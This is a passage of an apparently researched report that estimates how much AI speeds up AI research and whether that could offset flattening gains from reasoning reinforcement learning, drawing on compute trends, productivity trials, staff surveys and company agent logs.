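# Partial automation of AI research after gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flatten

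## What the scenario assumes and what has to be estimated

Partial automation of AI research means that AI systems do or speed up some of the work of building better AI systems, while people still do other work that progress depends on. Since late 2024, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have gained much of their new capability by scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the computing power used for it cannot keep growing at the recent rate. AI's help with research might make up for some or all of the resulting slowdown.

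### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable language models of its day. Its developer first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting the network's internal weights so that it predicts each next fragment. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. In reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), the model then attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests. Training reinforces the attempts that succeed, and over many rounds the model learns to reason at length before it answers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) attribute recent progress in math and coding to such fast, checkable feedback in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They add that after 2028 new internet text will probably not accumulate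 fast enough to sustain even today's pace.

Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. It competes for computing power ("compute") with training and with experiments, in which researchers test ideas before committing a full training run to them. Experiments take a surprisingly large share. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

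A researcher might suspect that presenting the training problems in a different order would teach the model faster. She writes the code or has an AI system write it, launches small training runs with and without the change, waits, and then tries to work out whether any difference is a real gain, noise or a bug. A few ideas pass this test and go on to larger runs. Somebody then decides which of those to include in the next full-scale model, and a bad choice can waste a training run of three months or more.

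AI helps much more with some parts of that week than with others. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmark results also leave out the ambiguous goals researchers have to manage and the long time it takes them to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

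### The scenario

The scenario assumes that reasoning RL stops delivering fast gains before AI can do all of AI research, and that AI by then speeds up research by a modest amount, from tens of percent to roughly a doubling. Flattening means that reasoning RL adds clearly less each year than it used to, while capability keeps rising through more training compute, better pretraining and new methods.

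If AI research were fully automated before the gains flattened, the flattening would matter much less, because AI systems could look for the next source of gains without waiting for people. If AI gave no useful help with research, progress would stay slower unless companies found more staff, more compute or a better method on their own.

The case in which AI gives researchers no useful help already looks out of date. Anthropic puts the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Full automation is harder to rule out. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. But those extrapolations extend a trend that began in 2024, and reasoning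 RL was scaling rapidly for most of that time. If reasoning RL drove much of the trend, extending it assumes that the gains from reasoning RL will continue, which contradicts this scenario.

### Four measures of progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The compute needed to match its error rate at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which works out to an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Other measures give different rates, and the estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

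Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, if a company trains its next model with four times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. Multiplying the two assumes that compute and better algorithms are interchangeable, which is only roughly right. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in very large training runs, so slower growth in compute would also limit some of the gains from better algorithms.

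The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one capability score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues relate the index to training compute with a slope of about 4.5 points per doubling of compute (arithmetic from their figure).

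The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes. Chan and colleagues estimate that this horizon doubled roughly every seven months in the earlier years and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Over 21 months, the slower rate gives three doublings, which multiply the horizon by 8, and the faster rate gives seven, which multiply it by 128, so a forecast depends heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses. Neither the index nor the time horizon measures how much a model helps with research, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that both have flaws.

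### The chain of estimates

To get from these measures to a forecast takes six estimates:

1. Pace lost: how much less capability arrives each year after flattening. This sets the break-even speedup, the factor by which algorithmic progress would have to rise to make good the loss.
2. Task speedup: how many times faster people get a given research task done with AI than without it.
3. Labor speedup: how many times more work the research staff as a whole gets done, counting the tasks that remain manual.
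4. Research speedup: how many times research effort as a whole rises, counting limited experiment compute as well.
5. Effect on progress: how much the research speedup adds to the yearly gain in capability.
6. Feedback: whether better models, put to work on research, raise the speedup further.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the ECI rose 10 points a year before the flattening and rises 8 points a year afterwards, 4 from better algorithms and 4 from more training compute. To return to 10 points a year, algorithms would have to contribute 6 points a year instead of 4, so the break-even speedup is 6/4, or 1.5.

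Now suppose that AI makes coding four times as fast and that coding used to fill half of a 40-hour week. The same work now takes 25 hours, 5 for coding and 20 for everything else, so the staff gets 1.6 times as much done in a week. But the company has no more chips for experiments than before. If a 1% increase in either labor or experiment compute raises research effort by half a percent, the research speedup is the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26. Algorithms then contribute about 5 points a year, for a total of 9.1. The fourfold speedup in coding therefore raises the overall pace by 13%, which restores about half of the pace lost when the gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flattened.

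The factor shrinks because each step adds something that AI did not speed up: first manual tasks, then experiment compute, then growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also note that research output rises less than the uplift on human tasks, since research needs more than labor. This ordering usually holds, but there can be exceptions. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. An AI that helped a company avoid failed experiments could raise research effort by more than the time savings alone would.

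A forecaster therefore has to identify which step any published figure belongs to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That threshold is a doubling of the overall pace, so it belongs to step five. A company whose engineers code four times as fast could still be far below it. Some steps are also better understood than others. In a research note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say the most uncertain relationship in that paper's model is the effect of more capable AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

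### A boost that fades, a higher pace, or acceleration

The same speedup today can have very different effects later, depending on what happens to the supply of ideas and to AI's role in finding them.

If AI makes research 1.3 times as productive and then stops improving, progress speeds up at first but slows back toward its old rate, because faster researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The researchers do keep a head start. If a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, efficiency ends up 1.3 times as high as it would have been, which is a lead of about three months when efficiency triples each year (illustrative arithmetic). A temporary boost like this is a poor offset for flattening, because it gives a one-time gain and flattening lowers the pace every year.

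For progress to stay faster than before, even without continuing to accelerate, AI must take over additional research tasks every year, so that research effort keeps growing faster than staff and compute alone would allow.

In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. This requires each gain in capability to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. From a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that current feedback is below that threshold but strengthening.

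The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers all three. According to the METR note, some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly includes cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress or where the gains soon fade. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore doesn't answer the forecaster's question.

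### From Good to Davidson

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". An explosion isn't certain even with such a machine, because improvements may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The argument also doesn't cover a machine that can do only half of the work.

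The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which doing more of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another. As machines become abundant, the tasks left to people come to limit research as a whole, and growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

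The model by Aghion and colleagues yields a version of each outcome. When ideas are getting harder to find, a single rise in the automated share of research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth is higher, because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Long-run growth in ideas then equals (growth in research staff + growth from automation) ÷ (1 − φ), where φ, a number below one, measures how much existing ideas help with finding new ones. For illustration, if staff grows 10% a year and automation adds another 5%, ideas grow 1.5 times as fast as with staff growth alone, whatever the value of φ. Full automation of research can make growth explode. However, the model takes the speed of automation as given, so better AI does not bring the next round of automation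 forward.

Tom Davidson connected the two in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, using effective compute as the link. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Partial automation is brief in that forecast, but it could last a good deal longer when gains from reasoning RL flatten, because one of the forces driving AI progress weakens.

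## Estimating the pace lost when reinforcement learning gains flatten

Gains from reasoning RL can flatten for two reasons. Developers may no longer be able to increase RL compute faster than training compute as a whole, or each increase may add less capability than before. Growth rates give a rough date for the compute limit. Diminishing returns are harder to forecast, because outsiders have only small experiments and a few company charts to go on.

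### When RL compute catches up with the total

Josh You of Epoch AI made the argument about compute in 2025. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 four months after o1 and said that o3 took ten times as much training compute. You takes this to mean RL compute alone. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult math competition. The model could hardly have scored that well if the chart counted all of its training compute.

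OpenAI did not give the absolute amount, so he looks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with benchmark scores close to o1's. Ege Erdil, writing in the same newsletter, had estimated that its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute), or 20% of the compute used for pretraining. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so RL compute was perhaps two orders of magnitude smaller.

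Total training compute grows about fourfold a year, while RL compute would grow a thousandfold a year if it increased tenfold every four months. In an illustrative calculation starting from DeepSeek-R1's level, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs in about 11 months, or in 8 to 15 months if each tenfold increase took three to five months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total. Josh You expected RL compute to reach this limit by 2026 if growth continued at o3's rate.

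Curves from OpenAI and DeepSeek show accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same gain. In an illustrative calculation on that assumption, RL delivers three such gains a year while its compute is catching up and 0.6 of one a year afterwards, a drop of 80%. The drop comes from slower growth in compute, so it would happen even if returns to RL did not worsen.

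The starting level of RL compute matters fairly little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a companion model to R1, whose RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. But RL compute that grows a thousandfold a year makes up a fivefold shortfall in three or four months.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that compute caused the gains. Josh You acknowledges that better data and algorithms may have produced most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case slower compute growth would slow progress less. He also says compute growth could stall early. Developers might run out of suitable problems, though they can use AI to generate harder ones, as Cursor did for its coding model Composer 2.5. The experiments needed to find out which problems and rewards work might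 also cost far more than the final run.

### RL's share of training compute in late 2026

Among the leading developers, xAI has come closest to disclosing the share of training compute it spends on RL. A chart in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 shows RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point in November 2025 but were probably not far off. None of the three seems to have published a figure for its 2026 models.

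Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has been more open. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, used more compute for post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL) than for pretraining, and still saw coding ability improve. Cursor says additional training and RL made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. That model starts from an open model built by Moonshot, so the figure is weak evidence of how a frontier developer divides its compute. Cursor's results do suggest that RL can keep improving a model after RL compute exceeds pretraining compute, at least for coding and on the company's own benchmark.

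Money may become the constraint before compute does. Chips sit idle more during RL than during pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL gets perhaps half as much useful work out of a chip as pretraining does, or less. To illustrate, if the figure is half, a company that splits its FLOP equally between pretraining and RL spends two-thirds of its training budget on RL.

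It is unsettled how far RL's share of training compute should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best share for RL grows with the total budget, because further pretraining helps less and less once the starting model is strong. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining keeps the largest share, and that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. This disagreement has a limited effect on the forecast, because once RL has half of training compute, giving it the rest would only double RL compute. At the old rate of tenfold every four months, a doubling took about five weeks (illustrative arithmetic). The period of very fast RL scaling is therefore over or nearly over for any developer near an even split.

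The rate that RL converges on could also fall. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't keep doing for long once they hold a large share of the world's supply.

### What each increase in RL compute buys

Ord estimates the returns to RL from a chart OpenAI published when it launched o1. One panel plots AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, with compute in each on a logarithmic scale that spans about a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for inference.

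Ord checks this against later models. On OpenAI's chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. o3, which had ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

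These returns were still good value while RL was cheap. If o3's tenfold increase in RL raised the cost of RL from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, it added about 9% to the total cost of training. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because it rests on a few points read off a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. That objection is only partly fair, since Ord found a later version of the chart that marks the relative amounts of compute. The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri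 and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one, though at far smaller scale. As an illustration, doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL while RL was a small part of the cost.

Epoch AI says the price of a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. So a model that reasons at length is expensive mainly when it is new. Falling prices make inference costs less of a problem, but they don't make RL itself scale any better.

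Khatri and colleagues provide the most careful public measurements of RL scaling, from experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fit the pass rate R on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run makes 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid (illustrative arithmetic). In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

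Khatri and colleagues chose a bounded curve because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. But their best recipe levels off at 61%, so that limit cannot fully explain the plateau. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer outputs and a larger model raised it too. The larger model overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer that has hit a ceiling therefore gains little from longer training and needs a better recipe or base model.

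Tan, Geng and colleagues get a curve with no ceiling in their range. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems and found that the failure rate L follows a power law:

log L = −k × log C + constant

For illustration, if k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the remaining failures. Each increase removes fewer failures than the last because fewer remain, but the gains don't stop. Larger models have a higher k, though the advantage grows little beyond 32 billion parameters. In the study, repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, which makes running out of problems less of a worry.

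Neither curve establishes what happens at the frontier. Tan and colleagues used at most around 10²⁰ FLOP per run, about a millionth of a frontier training run, and their models gained almost nothing outside math. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so early results can fit both shapes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a saturating curve and a straight one as approximations to the same process, and finds that how well either predicts later training depends on the training problems and the test. It also finds that RL on math raised some scores in other fields and lowered others, depending on the base model. A forecaster can expect diminishing returns within any one set of problems, but can't tell from these studies when broad capability will level off.

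### If total compute growth slows as well

So far the total has kept growing fourfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to METR's time horizon if it doesn't. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. In the long run this gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

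γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1%, and r is the returns to research effort, with experiment compute as the only form of effort. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon. With their γ of 0.454 and an r of 0.95, which they cite for OpenAI, fourfold yearly compute growth doubles the horizon about every 7 months and twofold growth about every 14 (illustrative arithmetic).

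They then apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. If returns to compute diminish, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. However, the evidence for the value of γ is thin, with only 30 data points from two families of models.

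This model has no separate term for RL, so it predicts no slowdown if RL flattens while total compute keeps growing at the same rate. It describes the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for the horizon over 2019–2025, but Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three months since 2024. If the rapid scaling of RL explains that difference, flattening would return the horizon to its older trend, and slower growth in total compute would then push it below that trend.

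The model also can't be used to estimate how much of the lost pace AI could restore. Whitfill and colleagues leave out research labor, so making researchers faster would not change its results. In a version that includes human staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Whether the gains have flattened yet

As of late 2026, no public measurement shows gains flattening. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at about 14 points a year in September. Ord has said he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, so his forecast cannot yet be tested.

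A steady overall pace could still hide a flattening in RL. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. OpenAI has since published figures for how well its pretrained models predict text before any RL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this pattern is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. If the figures are right, pretraining may already be replacing some of the gains that RL used to supply. To tell whether it is, an outsider would need results from the same base model after successive amounts of RL, which the largest developers rarely publish.

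### The break-even speedup

Suppose that growth in the ECI falls from about 15 points a year to about 8 (roughly its rate before April 2024), a loss of 7 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, so making up the loss would take about 1.6 extra doublings a year, or roughly a threefold increase. Threefold annual algorithmic progress already contributes about that much, so its pace would have to double. Because growth compounds, this break-even speedup of 2 means that efficiency rises about ninefold a year instead of threefold. This calculation is illustrative, not a published estimate.

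The result is sensitive to the threefold rate. Whitfill and colleagues derive 3.5-fold from their own model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. For the same loss, the break-even speedup falls from 2.6 at the low end of that interval to 1.3 at the high end.

The example also makes it easy to count RL's contribution twice. At 6.5 points per unit, fourfold growth in compute is worth 9 points a year and threefold algorithmic progress another 7. The total of 16 is slightly more than the 15 points that the index actually gained while RL was scaling fast. A separate contribution from RL should not be added, because these growth rates already include it. RL uses part of the training compute, and better RL methods raise algorithmic efficiency whenever the measure of efficiency covers post-training. The assumed pace after flattening is also too low to be consistent with these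 figures, since it allows only 8 points a year in total when compute growth alone should add 9.

One fix is to count RL as part of algorithmic progress. Compute then accounts for 9 of the 15 points and algorithms for 6. If RL accounted for half of those 6 and stopped contributing, the pace would fall to 12, and the other algorithmic work would have to double its 3 points to make up the loss. If RL accounted for a quarter, the other work would have to speed up by a factor of only 1.3.

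Another approach is to keep RL separate and use the slower years to recalculate how many points effective compute adds. If compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold in those years too, a gain of 8 points a year implies about 3.2 points per unit. Algorithms then contribute only 3.5 points a year, and they would need to contribute 10.5 to make up the missing 7.

| Accounting (illustrative) | ECI points a year before | After flattening | Of which algorithms | Break-even speedup |
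|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL added on top, 6.5 points per unit | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| RL is half of algorithmic progress | 15 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| RL is a quarter of algorithmic progress | 15 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| RL added on top, 3.2 points per unit | 15 | 8 | 3.5 | 3 |

Only the first row has numbers that contradict each other, even though its answer falls in the middle of the range. A forecaster who combines the 7-point loss from the last row with the 3 points of algorithmic progress from the second row would get a break-even speedup of 3.3, which does not match any consistent accounting in the table.

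## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers' tasks

Whether AI can provide a break-even speedup of 1.3 to 3 depends first on how much it speeds up individual tasks. The evidence comes from randomized trials, surveys, companies' logs of the work they give to AI agents (models that do a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results), and counts of the code staff write. Published figures range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a twelvefold gain, and much of that range arises because they measure different quantities.

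### One week, several speedups

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher used to spend her whole 40-hour week writing code that her project needed. With AI, she writes this code 1.5 times as fast. She now spends 36 hours on it and 4 hours on extras she would never have built without AI, such as an interactive dashboard for her data. AI lets her build these extras 20 times as fast as she could by hand, and they are worth about as much to the project as another 4 hours on the main code. The AI also writes 1.8 lines of code where she would have written one.

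This week's output would have taken her 134 hours by hand, 54 for the project's code and 80 for the extras. AI makes her 3.4 times faster at the tasks she now does. Her output in lines of code has risen sixfold, but the value of her work has risen only 1.5-fold, which is also the speedup on the tasks she would have had to do anyway.

A forecaster needs the 1.5 figure, and both of the easier measurements overestimate it. But if AI let her attempt something valuable that she could not have done by hand, the time saved on her old tasks would understate what she gained.

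### Randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns tasks by chance to be done with or without AI, so the two sets should be about equally hard. No other method protects against people using AI for the easier tasks.

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes the design. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them 20% more productive.

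That result is no longer a good measure of what AI does for researchers. The tools date from early 2025, the sample was small, and the developers were working on mature projects rather than AI research. Their misjudgment may still be informative, because they overstated their own speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 (calculated from the two percentages). But part of the error came from inexperience with AI, and staff at AI companies have had much more practice.

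METR started a second trial in August 2025, with a larger pool of developers and newer tools, and cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data are unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most reluctant to give it up. In a hypothetical case where half of all developers worked three times as fast with AI and stayed away, while the other half worked 1.2 times as fast and took part, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.2 times.

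Unfinished tasks probably biased the result in the same direction. METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The missing tasks are probably those that would have taken longest without AI. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

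Timing tasks also became difficult because developers had begun to run several agents at once. For example, a developer might start agents on four tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and have all four done after an hour and a half. If she logs 1.5 hours for each task, AI appears to have made her take 50% longer, even though she finished the four tasks 2.7 times as fast. METR called its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect and began redesigning the experiment. Forecasters therefore have no trustworthy trial result for the tools of 2026, and no trial result at all for frontier AI research.

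### What people report about their own work

Surveys are cheap and can cover a whole job, but they depend on people knowing how they would have fared without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, among them 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about the value of their work in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
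- how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The medians fell between 1.4 and 2. A separate question about speed, meaning how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI, had a median answer of 3. METR had expected that gap, for the reason the dashboard illustrates, but not the disagreement among the value questions. It had designed the months and fraction questions to produce matching answers, but the answers differed, so changing the wording is enough to change the result noticeably.

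Even the value figures may be too high, for several reasons. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group, though they may have overcorrected. Of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, METR could see public output from two, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

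Looking back, respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which was under way that month with different people, found a slowdown. Dividing the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 by the factor of 1.5 from that trial would give 0.9 to 1.3. This correction is probably too large for 2026, because many developers would no longer work without AI even for pay, but the survey alone cannot rule out a small gain.

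Anthropic's figures come from people much closer to frontier research. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a roughly fourfold gain in output. METR notes that this figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. It suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and imagine doing all of them by hand. In the invented week, that method gives 3.4 instead of 1.5.

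*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that the claim in its title has no settled meaning. On a straightforward reading, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic itself judged that AI had increased the overall pace of its progress by "well short" of a doubling. Research also needs computing power, so a fourfold labor speedup could produce a smaller gain in overall progress, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

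Anthropic's earlier surveys were even weaker, and those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

Reported gains have since grown quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to a METR review described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to. Infobae's *Anthropic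 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the company's. The polls may still show whether productivity is rising or falling if staff exaggerate by about the same amount each time, but nobody has shown that they do.

OpenAI asked researchers to choose between two options instead of estimating a speedup multiplier. Infobae (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. People can probably make this choice more reliably than they can estimate a multiplier, but it gives only a lower bound on the speedup, and that bound depends on how much one more engineer would help.

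### Logs of the work people delegate

Company logs record what agents did, so they don't rely on people's memory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, the median had reached $2,400, and agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May.

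These figures measure an input, the time agents spend working. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task or building an unneeded dashboard adds a full workday to the total. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal as well. Attendance at office hours may be a better indicator of speed on one kind of task, fixing failing experiments. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with this saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

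Success rates are a closer measure of task speedup. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up report from November, gives the share of delegated tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The rates would be too high if agents fail more often in those cases or if the AI judge overlooks mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

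OpenAI also cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for serving models. For illustration, suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 10% of the total to 50%. The overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52%, even though the agents had not improved at either.

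Something like this shift did happen. Between January and August, monitoring and answering technical questions, another kind of task agents do well, grew notably at OpenAI. But researchers also began giving agents longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of that effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The net bias could be upward or downward. OpenAI could find out which by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks.

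Even a reliable success rate doesn't give the speedup directly, because researchers also spend time instructing agents, checking their work and redoing failed tasks. Suppose a researcher hands an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes on instructions and 20 on checking the result, and does the task herself from scratch if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, she spends 179 minutes on average, so delegating saves her almost no time. At October's 46% she spends 137 minutes, a speedup of 1.3, and at 79% the speedup would be 2.3. These figures are illustrative, and they are conservative in that a failed attempt often leaves something she can use. She can also keep the tasks that agents are bad at. But the figures show how a steady rise in the success rate can take agents from nearly useless to clearly useful within a few months.

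Anthropic reports the share of work AI leads rather than how much it speeds up tasks. It says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to Infobae, humans were involved in all the measured tasks. As an illustration, if that 26% had taken up 26% of staff time and now took none, staff would get 1.35 times as much done. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with much of the other 74%, so the share alone is a poor measure of speedup.

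### Counting code

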